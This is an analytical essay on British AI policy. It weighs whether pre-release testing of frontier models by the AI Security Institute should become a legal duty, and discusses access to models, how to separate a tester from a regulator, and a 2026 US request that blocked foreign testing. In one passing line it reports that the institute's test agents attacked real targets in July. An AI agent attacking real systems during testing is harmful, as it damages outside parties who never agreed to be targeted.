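In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models. That September, *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a paper from a group convened by the Tony Blair Institute, cited media reports that the government planned a bill that would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. Two years later, neither had happened.

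Ministers were still keeping the option open on 8 July 2026, when Narayan told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach (eWEEK, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). He also defended the voluntary system, noting that AISI was already getting recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Within two months Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI.

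On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In October Narayan told MPs that Britain could not "rely solely" on developers to assess and manage the risks of their own products (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He offered more government expertise, better defences and the changes to the cyber bill.

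Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants to reach an international agreement he calls the Manchester Compact during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing risks. The recent Budget put £500 million towards projects that include testing frontier AI.

On 6 December, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, because Britain might lose access to the best models (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He added that no country could pass such a law on its own. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the concentration of development in the United States and China.

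This is hard to reconcile with Smith's view that the October clause would let the government require tests. The most likely explanation is that ministers want powers over serious incidents and essential services, but not a general duty that applies before every launch.

By publicly ruling out a testing law, Reynolds also weakened a threat that may encourage developers to cooperate with AISI, and Britain got nothing in return. He could have made the same point about international agreement without promising developers that Britain would not act alone.

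### Would a law cost Britain access?

Supporters of a law point out that a developer can refuse a voluntary test just when the public most needs one. A company that suspects its model is dangerous, or is racing a competitor to launch, has more reason to refuse than one that expects a good result. The blogger oliritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, adds that a warning from AISI could make a developer easier to sue for negligence, because the developer would have known about the danger. He expects companies to have less reason to share their models as the models become more dangerous.

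Opponents worry about two losses. Reynolds was talking about Britain's access to frontier models in general. Officials fear that AISI could lose its early access to American models because of a new regulator, according to the Guardian report that Constantin cites. A law could cause either loss without the other. A developer might sell its model in Britain on the normal date but stop giving AISI prototypes, or it might cooperate fully with testers but launch in Britain a month late.

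Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union. She blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so something else, such as data protection rules or commercial choices, must explain its figure. If the AI Act caused the whole difference between Britain and the EU, it would account for four percentage points.

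That is a real drawback, especially for security. Smith gives the example of a flaw that someone used OpenAI's tools to find in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. Defenders who get a new model late may face attackers who already have it. However, the figures suggest that a European-style law delays only a few releases. They probably cover a period mostly before the Commission could fine anyone, so the effect could still grow.

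Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a developer could give it up more easily. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about Parliament's legal power, but whether developers would accept the terms depends on how burdensome they are. A few weeks of testing by an institute they already work with is a small burden for access to a rich country's customers, while an open-ended power to block releases might not be.

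AISI's early access is easier to lose. A law can require a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it can hardly require the openness that helped AISI find serious flaws in 2025. A reluctant company could supply only what the law demanded and leave the testers to work out the rest. It could also reasonably object to giving a model without safeguards to an institute whose test agents attacked real targets in July.

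Compulsory access is therefore likely to be worse than the best voluntary access but much better than none. The law could set a minimum and companies could offer more when it suited them, but officials fear that companies would cut back to the minimum as soon as it existed.

### Separating the tester from the regulator

That fear is strongest if AISI itself becomes the regulator. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* argued against this in 2024, because AISI's influence depended on developers' trust in it as a technical body. The paper recommended giving the institute a legal basis and independence from ministers, but no regulatory powers. Its model was the National Data Guardian, an official who gives independent advice on the use of health data in England, while the privacy regulator handles enforcement.

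oliritchie would create the regulator but keep it apart from AISI, with strict limits on what the two could share. He points out that AISI already keeps companies' secrets from the competition and communications regulators, and that financial services solved a similar problem decades ago. This answers much of the objection.

But the two proposals differ on how much information the bodies should share. The 2024 paper proposed that AISI share relevant information with existing regulators, partly to help them hold developers to their commitments. oliritchie wants a barrier between AISI and the regulator. Developers will treat AISI as the regulator's laboratory if a lot of information passes through, but if none does, the regulator may approve a model that AISI knows to be dangerous.

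A strict barrier would also be expensive. The regulator would need its own specialists, and AISI already employs many of the few people in Britain who can do this work. In 2024 the government allocated £10 million to build up existing regulators' abilities in AI, compared with £400 million for AISI until the end of the decade. The two bodies would also compete for the same experts and ask the same developers for the same models, which would frustrate both the bodies and the developers.

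One workable compromise would let AISI keep ordinary findings confidential but require it to report any danger above a published threshold to the regulator. Developers would know in advance which findings would be reported. They might hold back information about the worst problems, but the regulator could use its own access power to look for those. Alternatively, the regulator could demand access to the model and let the developer choose an approved private tester, with AISI setting the methods. The 2024 paper favoured something like this, with AISI supporting outside assessments but not carrying out all of them.

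The EU has chosen the opposite arrangement, in which the AI Office both evaluates models and enforces the Act. If companies are less candid with an evaluator that also enforces the rules, a company that works with both bodies should volunteer less to the AI Office than to AISI. Researchers could test this by comparing what OpenAI or Anthropic gave each body before the same launch, which would be better evidence than either side's predictions.

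Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest instead that AISI prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers. Losing access would then be less damaging, but without access AISI would still be unable to examine an unreleased model.

### The test of September 2026

The American request in September is a hard test for all of these designs because it came from the developers' own government. Of the models involved, the public could use Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only American organisations could use Mythos 5.1.

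| Design, if it had been in force | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Powers like the AI Office's | Access likely, but probably after launch | Arguable, because the public Fable 5.1 shared the same model |
| Ada Lovelace Institute's regulator | Access before a British launch | Uncertain, because nobody was selling it in Britain |
| Clause in the cyber bill | Only if the developer counted as a critical supplier | Unlikely |
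| Business committee's powers to obtain and halt models | Access before launch if Parliament set a deadline | Depends on whether the law covered models not sold in Britain |
| Seoul commitments made binding | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

The last row matters because oliritchie wants to base his regulator on the Seoul commitments, and the government reportedly planned to make them binding in 2024. Those commitments let American companies rely on testing by American officials, so a British law would have to name British testers.

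Muncaster described the American action as a block on all testing bodies outside the United States, a broader account than Politico's, which concerned AISI. If Muncaster is right, the request covered the AI Office despite its new powers, though those powers gave it a legal route that AISI lacked.

Under a legal duty, the developers could have told the White House that British law left them no choice, and a request from the White House could not have overridden that law.

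But the American government could have responded with an export restriction like the one it imposed on Fable 5 in June. An American company facing both a British demand for a model and an American ban on exporting it would almost certainly obey the ban. It might then not pay a British fine, as Clearview apparently has not paid its European fines, or it might leave Britain. Pressing a legal claim could even have turned a temporary request into a formal restriction.

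Enforcement would also have been slow. The White House reportedly reversed its position within weeks, and in October AISI was testing new models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Few regulators could send a formal demand, hear the company's objections and impose a fine in that time, so a law would have helped only if the developers had obeyed it from the start.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's conditions on release avoid part of this conflict. If Britain required a test only before a model went on sale there, a developer could let American officials finish, then give the model to AISI and sell it to British customers later. British hospitals and banks would not be using an untested model in the meantime, but they would be waiting for one that their American competitors already had, which Reynolds wants to avoid.

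Waiting would protect Britain from only some dangers. A model that has sexual conversations with children does less harm in Britain if companies cannot sell it there. But as oliritchie concedes, a virus that someone made with an American model would not stop at the border. To guard against that kind of danger, AISI needs to test the model before its first release anywhere, and no British law could guarantee this without the American government's consent.

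A law would have been much more useful in March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro before giving it to AISI. No foreign government is known to have asked Google to wait. The company wanted British users and had worked with AISI before, so a clear deadline backed by a penalty would probably have been enough.
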